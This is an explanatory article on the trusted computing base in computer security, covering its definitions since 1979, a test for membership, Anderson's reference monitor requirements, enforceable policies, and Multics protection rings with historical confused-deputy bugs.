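# The trusted computing base: why keeping it small limits the harm from bugs

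## What a trusted computing base is

The trusted computing base (TCB) of a computer system is all the hardware, software and configuration that must be correct for the system's security policy to hold. Only a fault inside the TCB can break the policy, though faults elsewhere may do other kinds of harm. The idea comes from US military research in the 1970s into computers that people with different security clearances could share. Security engineers still use it to decide which parts of a system need the most careful examination, and they usually advise keeping the TCB small.

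### Policy, privilege and the kernel

A security policy specifies who or what may do which things to which data or resources. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gives the example of an airline. A reservation agent may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names the agent can supply. A boarding agent may also print a flight's passenger list. The airline might withhold that list from reservation agents so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management.

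People can breach such a policy by reading information without permission, changing it without permission, or stopping an authorized person from using the system. Saltzer and Schroeder's examples of the last kind include crashing the machine and firing a bullet into it. The three kinds of breach violate what are now called confidentiality, integrity and availability, respectively.

A computer can enforce a policy only if ordinary programs cannot bypass it, which requires help from the processor. In the simplest arrangement that Saltzer and Schroeder describe, a processor register holds two numbers, a base and a bound, which define the area of memory the running program may use. The hardware checks every memory reference against them. If the base is 40,000 and the bound 10,000, the hardware refuses a request for location 52,000. To stop programs from changing these limits, the processor keeps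 another bit that records whether it is in privileged mode, and it loads the register only when that bit is on. An ordinary program can turn the bit on only with an instruction that simultaneously transfers control to the operating system, at an entry point chosen by the system's designers.

The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in privileged mode. Because it can load the register that controls memory access, it can reach all of memory. Other programs run unprivileged and must request files, network connections and more memory from the kernel.

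A bug is any error in a program, such as a rounding mistake in a calculator. A bug is also a vulnerability if someone can use it to break the security policy, as when a login page accepts an empty password. Vulnerabilities are harder to notice than other bugs because, as Saltzer and Schroeder point out, people seldom attempt improper access during normal use, so an error that allows such access causes no visible trouble until somebody tries it.

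The harm a bug can do depends on what its program is allowed to access. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege is that every program and every user should have only the privileges the job requires. The principle is mainly meant to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces interactions among privileged programs and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse of a privilege. The military "need-to-know" rule applies the same principle to people.

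Least privilege also affects what belongs to the TCB. Take a program that makes small previews of photographs. If it can access the network and every file on the machine, a bug in it can expose all those files. If the kernel lets it only read one photograph and write one preview, the same bug can spoil only that preview. The program's code is the same in both cases, but in the second it is not part of the TCB for the other files, provided the kernel's checks are correct.

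### Trusted and trustworthy

A family going on holiday leaves a key with a neighbour who has agreed to water the plants. Trusting him, in the sense used here, means that he could empty the house and only his good conduct prevents it. Whether he is trustworthy is a separate question, which the family has to settle with evidence, such as ten years of living next door to him. The safety of the house depends on him and on the lock, but not on the woman across the road, who has no key, even though she may be more honest than he is.

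In computing, a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy. A component is trustworthy if there is good evidence that it will not fail. Plenty of software is not trustworthy but is still trusted, because someone installed it where it can do damage.

The older literature uses the word "trusted" loosely. In the *Glossary* of the 1985 edition of the Orange Book, the US Defense Department's criteria for judging secure computers, "trusted software" means the software portion of the TCB, whatever its quality. But a "trusted computer system", defined a few lines earlier, must have integrity measures good enough for handling a range of classified information at the same time.

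### Definitions since 1979

Nibaldi's 1979 MITRE Corporation report, *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, defined the TCB as "the totality of access control mechanisms for an operating system". This covered a basic protection environment, equivalent to a kernel that controls access, and a set of user services, comparable to those that trusted processes provide in kernel-based systems. Trusted processes are programs outside the kernel that are allowed to break its rules. The TCB included hardware and firmware but not administrative, physical or personnel measures. Nibaldi also described the TCB as an implementation of the reference monitor, the access-checking mechanism in James Anderson's 1972 report for the US Air Force.

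Under that definition, software belongs to the TCB if its job is to control access. The definition fits awkwardly with software that has another job but still runs in privileged mode. Nibaldi recognized this problem and warned that untrusted software in the privileged region could subvert the controls. The report allows designers to put software unrelated to security into the TCB for speed, but discourages it.

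Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, used the term for the kernel and trusted processes together. Some accounts trace the term to this paper, although Nibaldi's report is two years older. Rushby was interested in proof, and a proof about the kernel alone is not enough because a trusted process could abuse its exemption from the rules, or another program could take over that exemption. He complained that nobody had formally stated what must be proved about the kernel and trusted processes together. His definition does not mention hardware.

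The Orange Book defines the TCB as "the totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", including hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce a security policy. Correct enforcement depends on those mechanisms and on administrators entering settings, such as a user's clearance, correctly. The book first appeared on 15 August 1983, and the Defense Department adopted it in December 1985, according to a companion guide in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Rainbow Books*. *DoD Standard 5200.28*, a summary of the changes between the two editions, shows that the 1985 revision added a sentence to the definition, saying that a TCB consists of one or more components that together enforce a unified policy over a product or system. The definition has outlasted the book, which is part of the Department of Defense Computer Security Center's *DoD Rainbow Series* (1985),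 a set of publications whose catalogue entry gives a withdrawal date of 1 January 2000.

The Orange Book's chapter *Rationale Behind the Evaluation Classes* is stricter. It requires designers to build the TCB so that the elements outside it "need not be trusted to maintain protection". It also includes the relevant application code in the TCB, along with operating system code, when a policy concerns things that have meaning only to an application. In some systems the TCB is the entire system.

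Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, defined the TCB as a small amount of software and hardware on which security depends, as distinct from a much larger amount that "can misbehave without affecting security". In one of their examples, the reader of a digitally signed message can check the signature, so the place that stored the message and the channel that carried it are outside the TCB. They then corrected their definition to say that a failure outside the TCB may make the system refuse access it should have granted, but must never make it grant access it should have refused. They called a system with this property "fail-secure".

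In the lecture slides *Security in Distributed Systems*, Lampson (2005) shortened the definition to "everything that security depends on" and listed configuration as part of the TCB, along with hardware and software. He also named a separate TCB for each policy. For a policy that allows only outgoing web access, his list of TCB components begins with the firewall.

The definitions differ on whether the TCB includes people and settings. Nibaldi left them out, the Orange Book made them a separate condition, and Lampson partly included them. The definitions also differ on size. Lampson and colleagues make smallness part of the definition, whereas under the Orange Book a system can have an enormous TCB and be the worse for it. The difference with the largest practical consequences is whether the TCB's parts are identified by purpose or by effect. An inventory by purpose contains the parts designed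 to protect the system. An inventory by effect also contains parts such as a sound-card driver that runs in the kernel. An attacker who exploits a vulnerability in that driver gains the kernel's privileges whatever the driver was for, so the inventory by effect is the one to rely on.

### A test for membership

Under the definition by effect, we can test whether a component is in the TCB by asking whether it could misbehave in any way that makes the policy fail.

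The first step in applying the test is to write down the policy, because the answer depends on its exact wording. The next is to choose a component and suppose that an enemy has replaced it with his own version, while every other component works as it should. The phrase "in any way it can" includes unlikely failures, but only those the replacement could cause with the access that the rest of the system gives it.

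Suppose a doctor's practice keeps its patients' test results on a computer, and patients log in over the internet to download their own. An unprivileged web server program checks the passwords and sends the files. A second program counts visits for the monthly statistics. It can read a log of visiting times but has no access to the results or the network. A third program encrypts a copy of the results every night and sends it to a storage company, while the practice keeps the key. The confidentiality policy is that the machine releases a patient's results only to someone who has logged in as that patient. The availability policy is that a patient who logs in during opening hours receives the results within a minute.

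| Component | In the TCB for confidentiality? | In the TCB for availability? |
|---|---|---|
| Processor and memory | Yes | Yes |
| Kernel, with its drivers | Yes | Yes |
| Web server program | Yes: it chooses which file goes to whom | Yes |
| Network card | Yes, if it can read memory directly | Yes |
| Backup program | Yes: it reads the results before encrypting them | Yes, unless the kernel caps its use of the machine |
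| Visit counter | No | Yes, unless the kernel caps its use of the machine |
| Internet provider | No, if the connection is encrypted and the patient's browser checks that it has reached the right machine | Yes |
| Storage company | No: it holds only encrypted copies | No: a download does not involve it |

The web server program is in the TCB for this policy because it can read every result and send it to anyone. This is true even though the program has no special processor privileges and the operating system's designers would leave it out of their own TCB.

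The network card carries only encrypted traffic, but it could still leak data if it can read memory directly. Many devices move data by direct memory access, which means they read and write memory without going through the processor. Rushby explains that on most machines of his day, these transfers used absolute addresses and so bypassed the memory protection. A malicious card could therefore copy results out of memory and send them anywhere, unless other hardware restricted which addresses it could reach.

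Whether the internet provider is in the TCB for confidentiality depends on the wording of the policy. The provider cannot read the results, but it can see who connects to the practice and when. Saltzer and Schroeder call this kind of inference "traffic analysis". If the policy also required that nobody learn who the patients are, the provider would be in the TCB for confidentiality too.

The trusted computing base for availability differs from the one for confidentiality, and each includes components the other doesn't. The internet provider matters only for availability, because it can cut patients off but can't read their results. If the kernel limits the backup program's share of processor time and network capacity, that program matters only for confidentiality. It can't delay a download, but it can still leak every result it reads.

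Rushby's paper describes a real system with the same split, the Secure User Environment. This small kernel from the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment in England ran several programs in turn on one minicomputer. To keep the kernel simple, its designers let each program run until it voluntarily gave up the processor. The kernel kept the programs apart to protect confidentiality, but every program was in the TCB for availability, because any program that never gave up the processor would have stopped all the others. Rushby accepted this because the whole machine served a single function, so he counted denial of service as a matter of reliability rather than security. Early documents also put less emphasis on availability. Nibaldi's four example policies do not specifically address denial of service, and the 1985 revision of the Orange Book added an emphasis on preventing the disclosure of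 data. A claim that a system has a small TCB usually concerns confidentiality and integrity, and may not hold for availability.

The test can miss components because it examines them one at a time. Suppose the practice adopts a third policy, that no patient's results may ever be lost. The results are stored both on the disk and with the storage company, so they survive if either one fails but are lost if both do. Call a set of components sufficient if the policy holds whenever all the members of the set are correct, whatever the other components do. The test finds the components that belong to every sufficient set. Here the disk and the storage company belong to different sufficient sets, and neither belongs to all of them, so the test misses both.

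Designers sometimes create this situation on purpose. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend mechanisms that need two keys, held by different people or programs, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise the protected information. To cover such cases, the test needs a second round in which everything left outside the TCB misbehaves at once. The list for confidentiality stays the same after this round, because the visit counter, the internet provider and the storage company, working together, would have only visiting times, connection records and encrypted files.

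### Administrators, settings and screens

The practice's administrator can read every file and change every password, so by the test the administrator is part of the TCB. Most definitions nevertheless leave people out, which is practical because nobody can inspect a person line by line, or prove things about them, as one can with a program. It is sensible to record the administrator as an assumption next to the list of components. The administrator's laptop, however, belongs on the list itself, because it is ordinary hardware and software, and a malicious program on it could send commands in the administrator's name. It is easy to forget because it may be in another building.

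A count of lines of code misses configuration files, but one wrong line in the web server's settings can publish the whole folder of results even when every program works as intended. The settings file is therefore in the TCB, and so is every program that can write to it. Saltzer and Schroeder show how far this can lead by asking whether someone named O'Hara could get access to file X. To answer, one must check whether O'Hara has access now, whether he can change the record of who has access, whether he can change the record of who may change that record, and so on. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend that such records list who may have access rather than who may not. Someone left off a list of permitted users by mistake will complain that he is locked out, but a name missing from a list of exclusions lets somebody in, perhaps without anyone noticing.

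A screen is in the TCB whenever the policy relies on a decision that a person makes from what the screen shows. Rushby describes the ACCAT Guard, which passed messages between a highly classified computer system and a less classified one. A human "Security Watch Officer" had to review each message going to the less classified system and decide whether to release it. If the display showed one text while the Guard sent another, the officer could approve a leak without knowing it, so the display and all the software that determines what appears on it are as critical as the code that sends the message. An ordinary password prompt is critical too, because a program that can imitate it convincingly can collect the password. The Orange Book's glossary calls the defence a "trusted path". It lets a person at a terminal communicate directly with the TCB, only the person or the TCB can start it, and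 untrusted software cannot imitate it.

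## The reference monitor and its three requirements

The reference monitor that Nibaldi's TCB implements came out of work for the US Air Force, which wanted users with different clearances to share a computer, although some would work from terminals in unsecured places and many would write their own programs. A panel of specialists studied the problem between February and September 1972, and *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the panel's conclusions.

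### The hostile user and the limits of patching

The Air Force usually cleared every user of a machine for the most secret information on it. Otherwise it ran jobs on separate computers, or at night with the remote terminals disconnected. Anderson's panel estimated that these practices cost about $100 million a year. Guards, locked rooms and encrypted lines could keep outsiders away from a shared machine, but they could not stop what the panel called a malicious user, who has a legitimate account and can run any program he writes.

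Such a user attacks the operating system through the services it provides to programs. Anderson (1972) explained in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* that the machines of the time checked the memory references of users' programs but usually suspended the check while the operating system was running, because the operating system had to reach all of memory. Suppose a user's program requests that a record be copied from the disk to an address inside the operating system. If the copying routine fails to reject the request, it overwrites part of the operating system with data the user chose. The attacker can then read any file on the machine, often including the list of passwords.

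The usual way to look for such flaws was to have a "tiger team" of programmers try to break in, and then correct whatever they found. Anderson objected that the result depends heavily on who is in the team. If a team finds nothing, the system's security is still unknown. No known team had yet failed to break in. After one successful break-in, programmers made more than 250 changes to a large operating system, which took 10 to 15 person-years including testing. An attack on the repaired system then succeeded with less than one person-week of work.

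The panel estimated that an attacker would spend less than $3,000 to break into an ordinary system. Repairing the known flaws would cost the owner about $500,000 and raise the attacker's cost to $8,000. Rewriting selected parts of the operating system might raise it to $100,000 or more. The panel based these rough figures on experience with break-ins. It entered "blocked" for a completely redesigned system, but this was a prediction, since no such system existed yet.

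Anderson called patching "futile" for this purpose unless it had a better technical foundation. Tinto (1992), in *The Design and Evaluation of INFOSEC Systems*, a report for the US National Computer Security Center, added that nobody can tell when the process is complete. Testers may stop finding flaws because none are left or because they have run out of skill or stamina.

### Always invoked, tamperproof and small

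The panel proposed instead to check every access against a list of permissions. In Anderson's terms, a subject is something that acts, such as a user or a running program, and an object is something it acts on, such as a file, a device or another program. A reference monitor checks each reference by a subject to an object. Anderson pictured the permissions as a matrix with a row for each subject and a column for each object, taken from a 1972 paper by Graham and Denning. If the entry in the payroll program's row and the salary file's column is "read", the monitor lets the program read the file but not change it.

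Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking, which can fail if it misses any one of them. It must always be invoked, it must be tamperproof, and it must be small enough that its analysis and testing can be shown to be complete.

Honeywell's HIS 635 computer, running the GCOS III operating system, had a simple memory check that users' programs could not alter, but the check was not always invoked. As in Saltzer and Schroeder's example, a hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. Programs relied on GCOS III for input and output, and most of GCOS III ran with the check suspended, even when working on a user's behalf. A user who could not reach someone else's memory directly could therefore try to make the operating system do it for him.

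Under Anderson's rule, any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism and must itself be tamperproof and small enough to examine. The trusted processes described earlier belong to the TCB for the same reason. In GCOS III, the rule adds 200,000 to 300,000 instructions to the mechanism, which Anderson considered far too many to analyse completely.

The Burroughs 6700 had a different weakness. It used descriptors, words in memory that record what a program may do with a particular object. Hardware can consult a descriptor at every reference, so the check can be simple and unavoidable. However, Anderson noted that the 6700 left some descriptors where users' programs could reach them. A program that can rewrite its own permissions will pass every check. The Q-32, an early time-sharing computer, gave its operating system even less protection, because its processor had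 only one protection state. In *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question*, Schafer recalls that he and a few colleagues discovered by accident how to subvert the system's carefully designed policies and mechanisms.

Suppose a monitor has 300,000 instructions, and no program can bypass or alter it. A mistake in its code makes it read the wrong row of the matrix for any user whose name is exactly 32 letters long. That user receives another person's permissions, even though the monitor meets the other two requirements. Testers will miss the mistake unless they try a name of that length. Even if the monitor had no such mistake, nobody could verify that in so much code, so there would be no basis for certifying the system. The other two requirements also depend on the monitor being small, because people have to examine it to know that programs cannot bypass or alter it.

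The designers of ADEPT-50, an earlier time-sharing system, had followed similar reasoning. Weissman's *Security Controls In The ADEPT 50 Time Sharing System* lists among their aims an isolated security mechanism that people could scrutinize for correctness and completeness. Anderson gave no maximum size, and the Orange Book's *Rationale Behind the Evaluation Classes* later interpreted the third requirement as simple organization. The Orange Book also accepted systems too large or complex to meet the requirement fully, but only in the lower classes, because evaluators had to judge them mainly by testing, which could not be exhaustive.

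### Monitor, kernel and policy

The reference monitor is an abstraction, the idea that something checks every reference. Anderson called the hardware and software that implement it the "reference validation mechanism". He used "security kernel" for the software part of that mechanism together with the system's other access controls, such as those that decide who may log in. The usage soon shifted, and the *Rationale* says Anderson defined the security kernel as a "combination of hardware and software", although his report uses those words to define the reference validation mechanism.

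A security kernel also differs from an operating system's kernel, which in GCOS III included most of the operating system. A security kernel should contain only the parts that enforce the policy, and separating them is useful only if the rest of the operating system lacks the privilege to bypass that enforcement.

The TCB can include more than the security kernel. Anderson's concept assumes that the system has identified each user correctly, that the hardware works, and that other measures protect the building, the terminals and the communication lines. If a faulty password program outside the security kernel identifies a visitor as the commanding officer, the monitor will give the visitor the officer's permissions, even though the monitor itself is working correctly. The password program therefore meets the test for membership in the TCB.

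The policy is separate from the mechanism that enforces it. An administrator can change who may read a file by editing an entry in the matrix, without changing the monitor's code.

### Policies that a monitor can enforce

A monitor can observe what a program has done and what it is about to do, but it has no knowledge of what the program will do later. In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which policies such a monitor can enforce if all it can do about a violation is stop the program. He treated each run of a program as a finite or infinite sequence of steps. An enforceable policy must meet these conditions:

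- The policy judges each run on its own, without comparing it with other possible runs. We can then write p(s) for the statement that the policy allows run s.
- If p(t) is false for a finite run t, then p(ts) is false for every continuation s. The program might end at t, so the monitor has to stop it before it gets there and cannot wait for later steps to put matters right.
- If p(s) is false, there is some number i such that p is already false for the first i steps of s. Otherwise the monitor would never reach a point at which it should act.

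A policy that meets these conditions is a safety property, meaning a rule that some bad thing never happens. Any violation can be identified from a finite record of events up to that point.

One of Schneider's examples is a policy that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs to record only whether the program has read a file. Suppose the program sends a message, reads a file, does a calculation and tries to send another message. The monitor allows the first three steps, then stops the program before the fourth.

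Some important policies fall outside this class. One example is the policy that a program's output must reveal nothing about a secret number. A single run cannot show whether a program complies, because that depends on whether a different number would have changed the output. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter policy, such as the ban on sending after reading, but it will also stop harmless messages. In the extreme case, the monitor would keep the secret by letting the program do nothing, which would make the program useless.

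Availability is difficult for another reason. A rule that nobody may wait forever for a resource is not a safety property, because any finite wait might still end. Adding a time limit, such as 60 seconds, makes the rule a safety property, but Schneider showed that the monitor still can't enforce it, because stopping the program does not stop the clock. The monitor could enforce a limit counted in the program's own steps. Basin et al. (2012) later refined the theory by distinguishing actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

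Schneider also considered a company that takes payment for a service. A monitor can prevent the company's program from doing anything else between taking a customer's money and serving that customer. But it cannot ensure that the customer gets the service, because the program may stop after taking the money.

A monitor that can do more than stop the program could solve this problem. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors that can also suppress a program's actions and insert others. Suppose the policy is that no payment may go through without the service. When the program tries to take the payment, the monitor holds it back until the program tries to provide the service, then releases both together. If the program ends first, the payment never takes effect. A monitor that can only stop the program must either allow the payment and risk the program ending before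 it provides the service, or refuse every payment.

This policy is not a safety property, because a run containing only a payment violates it, but adding the service makes the run acceptable. Schneider had thought that replacing a forbidden step with an acceptable one, instead of stopping the program, would make no material difference. In the payment example, however, the monitor's extra power comes from delaying an action before it takes effect.

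A monitor that can insert actions helps when a program fails to do something it should. One of Ligatti and colleagues' examples is a policy that a program must release a resource within ten steps of acquiring it. If the program has not released it by the ninth step, the monitor can insert the release itself.

Ligatti and colleagues require that everything an enforcement mechanism lets out obey the policy, and that the mechanism preserve the meaning of runs that were already acceptable. The second standard rules out a monitor that suppresses everything. It can also rule out holding back a payment, because a company's program that waits for confirmation that the money has arrived before providing the service would wait forever. A monitor also cannot insert an action that requires a password or secret key it does not have.

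Both theories assume that Anderson's first two requirements are met. A monitor cannot stop or edit an action that bypasses it, and its decisions cannot be relied on if the program can change the monitor's code or record of past steps.

### A perfect monitor with the wrong policy

A monitor that meets all of Anderson's requirements still permits harm if the policy permits it. Suppose the only rule on a military computer is that people may read files up to the level of their clearance. An officer with a secret clearance uses a text editor that an enemy has modified. The editor runs with the officer's permissions, reads a secret file and copies its contents into an unclassified one. A user with no clearance then opens the unclassified file. The monitor checks each access and correctly allows it, because the rule doesn't restrict writing.

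The Bell and LaPadula model, which the Air Force sponsored after Anderson's report, adds a rule to prevent this. A program with access to secret information may not write to a less classified file, unless the model exempts it as trusted. The *Rationale* describes a theorem about the model: if a system starts in a secure state and applies only the model's rules, it stays secure. The theorem relies on the model's own definition of "secure", which may not cover everything the system's owners want to protect.

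A sensible policy can also go wrong when someone translates it into checks. Schneider warned that a ban on sending messages after reading files works only if the designers have identified every way to send and every way to read. For example, a program might pass on information through the names it gives to files in a shared folder, and the monitor will allow this if nobody has classed naming a file as sending.

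Tinto therefore wanted designers and evaluators to state the properties that the whole system must have before choosing mechanisms. If they begin with a list of desired features, such as passwords and access lists, an evaluation can confirm only that the system has those features.

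## Protection rings and calls into privileged code

An ordinary program has to be able to call privileged programs for services such as reading a file, without gaining their privileges. One way to arrange this is with protection rings, a nested series of privilege levels that the processor enforces. Ring 0 has the most privilege. Multics, a time-sharing system that MIT helped develop, had eight rings.

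### Rings, brackets and gates

Multics divided memory into segments, each holding a program or some data. For every segment that a user's process could reach, the processor had a descriptor that recorded where the segment was and what the process could do with it. *A Hardware Architecture for Implementing Protection Rings* (Schroeder and Saltzer, 1972) described a new processor that would enforce the rings almost entirely in hardware. The processor already had to read the descriptor at every memory reference to find the segment, so checking permissions at the same time added little work.

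The protection rings are numbered from 0 to 7 and nested, so a process running in one ring may do everything it could do in any higher-numbered ring. A process changes rings as it moves from one program to another. It might run a user's program in ring 4, then a procedure of the supervisor (the privileged part of Multics) in ring 0, then the user's program again.

Each descriptor has separate flags for reading, writing and executing. If a flag is off, that action is impossible in every ring. The descriptor also has three ring numbers, with R1 ≤ R2 ≤ R3, which set the range of rings, or bracket, in which each action is possible. For example, a notice to users might have R1 = 1, R2 = 5 and R3 = 5, with its execute flag off. A supervisor procedure might have R1 = 0, R2 = 0 and R3 = 5, with its write flag off.

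| Action | Rings that may perform it | Notice | Supervisor procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write | 0 to R1 | 0 and 1 | None |
| Read | 0 to R2 | 0 to 5 | 0 |
| Execute directly | R1 to R2 | None | 0 |
| Call through a gate | R2 + 1 to R3 | None | 1 to 5 |

The execute bracket has a lower limit so that a procedure cannot accidentally run with more privilege than its author intended. Setting this limit at R1 also prevents any program from altering code that a more privileged ring will run, because only rings numbered R1 or lower can write to the segment and only rings numbered R1 or higher can execute it.

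A gate is a location where programs in outer rings may enter a segment. Suppose a supervisor procedure checks that the caller owns a file before deleting it. A caller that could jump straight to the deletion would skip the check, so the processor accepts calls from outer rings only at gates. All of a segment's gates are at its beginning, and the descriptor records how many there are. Moving to an outer ring needs no such control, because a program can only lose privileges by doing so.

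In Multics, ring 0 contained the basic operations of access control, input and output, and the sharing of memory and processors. Accounting was in ring 1, and ordinary users' programs ran in ring 4. Rings 2 and 3 were available for users' own protected programs, such as one that answered questions about sensitive data and logged every request. Users could run an untested or borrowed program in ring 5, where it could not damage their other files. Programs in rings 6 and 7 could not call the supervisor at all, so a teacher could run a student's program in ring 6 and grade it with another program in ring 4.

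Multics could also restrict a gate to certain users. For example, only system administrators could use the gate for registering new users. To prevent users from giving their own code more privilege, the system did not let a program in ring n set R1, R2 or R3 below n.

### A call from ring 4 to ring 0 and back

Suppose a user's program is running in ring 4 on the processor that Schroeder and Saltzer described. It calls a supervisor procedure in ring 0 to get the length of a file, passing the file's name and a location in its own memory for the answer.

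1. The program makes a list of the addresses of its arguments, which are the file's name and the location for the answer. It loads the address of this list into a pointer register. The register also holds a ring number, which the processor never lets fall below the current ring. Here it is 4.
2. The program executes the CALL instruction. The processor reads the procedure's descriptor and checks that ring 4 may call it and that the call goes to a gate. It then changes the current ring to 0.
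3. The procedure needs a stack, which is an area for temporary data. Each ring has its own, and the processor works out which one to use from the new ring number. The caller therefore cannot make the supervisor put its temporary data somewhere harmful.
4. The procedure writes the file's length to the location in the list. The processor checks this write as if a program in ring 4 had attempted it.
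5. The procedure executes the RETURN instruction, using a pointer that the caller had in a register when it made the call. The ring number in that pointer is at least 4, so the procedure cannot return to the caller in a more privileged ring. The processor also raises the ring number in every other pointer register to at least 4, so that the caller does not inherit a pointer with the supervisor's privileges.

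The check in step 4 uses an effective ring, e, which the processor calculates from four numbers:

e = max(current ring, ring in the pointer register, ring in the list entry, R1 of the segment containing the list)

The procedure can write to a segment only if e is no greater than its R1. In the example, e = max(0, 4, 4, 4) = 4, so the write succeeds if the location is in the user's own segment, where R1 = 4. If the user instead supplied the address of a supervisor table with R1 = 0, the processor would refuse the write, even though a procedure in ring 0 may normally write there.

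The formula includes the R1 of the list's segment because that is the least privileged ring that could have altered the address. The ring number in the list entry helps when a procedure passes on an argument it received from another procedure. If a program in ring 5 supplies an address to ring 4, which passes it to ring 0, the list entry still contains the number 5.

A call to the supervisor on this processor uses the same instructions as a call between two ordinary procedures. On the older Honeywell 645, whenever a call changed rings, the processor interrupted the program and ran extra supervisor software. Schroeder and Saltzer found that designers who expect such calls to be slow put too much in the most privileged ring, ring 0. In the Multics software for controlling typewriters, only starting the device and copying data to and from shared memory needed protection. But the whole package,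 including the code that converted character codes, was in ring 0.

### The confused deputy

The 645 also lacked the effective-ring check, so the supervisor had to check its arguments in software. *Ancillary Reports* (Clark, 1977) reprints a 1973 memo by Saltzer about a bug that programmers had recently repaired in this software. The bug involved indirect pointers. An ordinary pointer gives the address of an argument, but an indirect pointer gives the address of a word containing another address, which the processor follows.

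An attacker could store the address of a supervisor table in a word of his own memory, then call a supervisor procedure and give it an indirect pointer to that word as the place for its result. The software checked that he could write to the word but did not check the address stored there. When the procedure wrote its result, the processor followed that address and overwrote part of the table. The programmers fixed the bug by making the software reject indirect pointers as arguments.

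The attacker entered ring 0 through a proper gate, and code in ring 0 was allowed to write to the table. The supervisor was a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it.

The term comes from a story in Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. Tymshare, which sold computer time, kept a compiler (a program that translates other programs into machine instructions) in a directory called SYSX. The compiler wrote usage statistics to a file in that directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging information. One user named Tymshare's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging information replaced the billing records.

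Checking the file's name would not have solved the problem. If the compiler rejected every name in SYSX, it would block people who had legitimate access to that directory. Rejecting only the billing file would leave the other sensitive files there exposed, and Tymshare would have to change the compiler each time it added another. Hardy noted that the compiler's code had been correct when written; it became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write in SYSX.

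Hardy explained that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own permission, and could not specify which to use. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between them, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority. The Multics supervisor also had two sources, ring 0 and its caller. The effective-ring check solved the problem for addresses by making the supervisor use its caller's authority unless explicitly programmed otherwise.

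### What the hardware checks missed

Honeywell built the effective-ring check into the 6180, which replaced the 645. In a 1973 memo, Saltzer expected this to fix the indirect-pointer bug automatically, along with about 30 other address-checking faults. On the 645, programmers had to specify by hand how each gate would use its arguments. A 1974 memo in Clark's collection lists 20 gates that checked an argument incorrectly. Typically, the programmer had specified that a procedure would only read an argument, but the procedure also wrote to it. A user could therefore supply the address of data he was allowed to read but not change, and the supervisor would overwrite it. The 6180 needed no such specification because it checked each reference as it happened.

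The new hardware also helped when the supervisor kept a pointer for later use. On the 645, the system for sending messages between processes stored a pointer to a table in the user's memory. The user could then replace the table's segment with one he could only read, and the supervisor would write messages into it. On the 6180, the stored pointer included the user's ring number, so the write failed.

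The hardware checks only the address of an argument. As Saltzer explained in *Protection and Control of Information Sharing in Multics* (1974), the called program still has to check the argument's value, which is difficult if the value can change after the check. Another 1974 memo in Clark's collection, by Forsdick and Reed, describes two ways an attacker can exploit this. The attacker can have a second process alter the value between the check and the use. The attacker can also pass a form of address that moves to the next location each time the supervisor refers to it, so that the supervisor checks a harmless value and then uses a different one.

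Forsdick and Reed examined about 170 entry points to ring 0 and found 51 that referred to an argument more than once. They knew how to exploit nine of these. One let a user stop any process on the machine, and another let a user print on a printer assigned to someone else. Their remedy was for the supervisor to copy each argument into its own memory, then check and use only the copy. Both of their search methods missed another hole, which Richard Bisbey of the University of Southern California pointed out.

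The 6180's check would not have protected Tymshare's billing records either. The user supplied a file name, a string of characters in memory he was entitled to use. The damage happened when the compiler asked the operating system to open the file with that name, because the request used the compiler's authority.

### Rings in present processors

The x86 processors made by Intel and AMD have four rings. *CPU Rings, Privilege, and Protection*, an introduction to the Intel design, explains that the rings protect memory, the input and output ports that connect to devices, and the use of certain machine instructions. Linux and Windows use only ring 0, for the kernel, and ring 3, for applications. One reason is that these systems protect memory in fixed-size blocks called pages, and x86 page protection distinguishes only between ring 3 and the other three rings. Many other processors have only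 two basic levels, so an operating system designed to run on several kinds of processor cannot rely on more.

Linux uses only two rings, so the kernel's file systems, drivers and network code all have the same privileges as the code that manages memory. As in Multics, applications can enter ring 0 only at points the kernel defines, but the kernel has to use software to check the addresses they supply. On x86, references to segments include a ring number that can serve the same purpose as the one in a Multics pointer, but 64-bit systems make little use of segments.

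Some software has more control than the kernel. A hypervisor, which lets several operating systems share one machine, runs in a separate processor mode and controls which memory and devices each system's kernel can reach. Firmware, the software that manufacturers build into a machine, can run in system management mode, which has its own memory that the kernel cannot normally read. Engineers sometimes call these levels ring −1 and ring −2, although the processor does not use those numbers. Malicious firmware or a malicious hypervisor could usually read or alter the kernel's memory, so both belong to the TCB for any policy that the kernel enforces.

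### What a single order cannot express

Suppose a company's payroll program calls a tax program from another firm. The company does not want the tax program to read its staff records, apart from the salaries needed for the calculation. The other firm does not want the payroll program to read its method. If the tax program is in ring 2 and the payroll program is in ring 3 of the same process, the tax program can read all the staff records. Swapping their rings lets the payroll program read the tax firm's method, and putting both programs in the same ring exposes both the records and the method.

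No other choice of rings would help, because rings require one program's permissions to include all of the other's, and each of these programs needs access to something the other must not reach. The two programs could run in separate processes with different access lists, but they would then have to exchange messages or share segments instead of making ordinary calls.

Schroeder and Saltzer acknowledged that rings cannot protect "mutually suspicious programs" in the same process from each other. They accepted this because nested privileges are easy to understand and cheap to build into a processor. When an outer ring calls an inner one, the called procedure automatically has access to any argument its caller is entitled to pass. When an inner ring calls an outer one, the called procedure may lack that access, so their hardware left such calls to supervisor software.

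Nesting also means that every program has to trust everything in ring 0. In Saltzer's account, about 400 of Multics' 2,000 program modules were in the most protected area. A 1973 census measured that area at about 157,000 words of code and fixed data. A mistake in any of these modules could defeat the system's protection. Moving a module from ring 0 to ring 1 protects ring 0 from the module's mistakes, and programmers can then change the module without rechecking ring 0. But the module is still in the TCB for a user's files in ring 4, because ring 1 can reach everything that ring 4 can.

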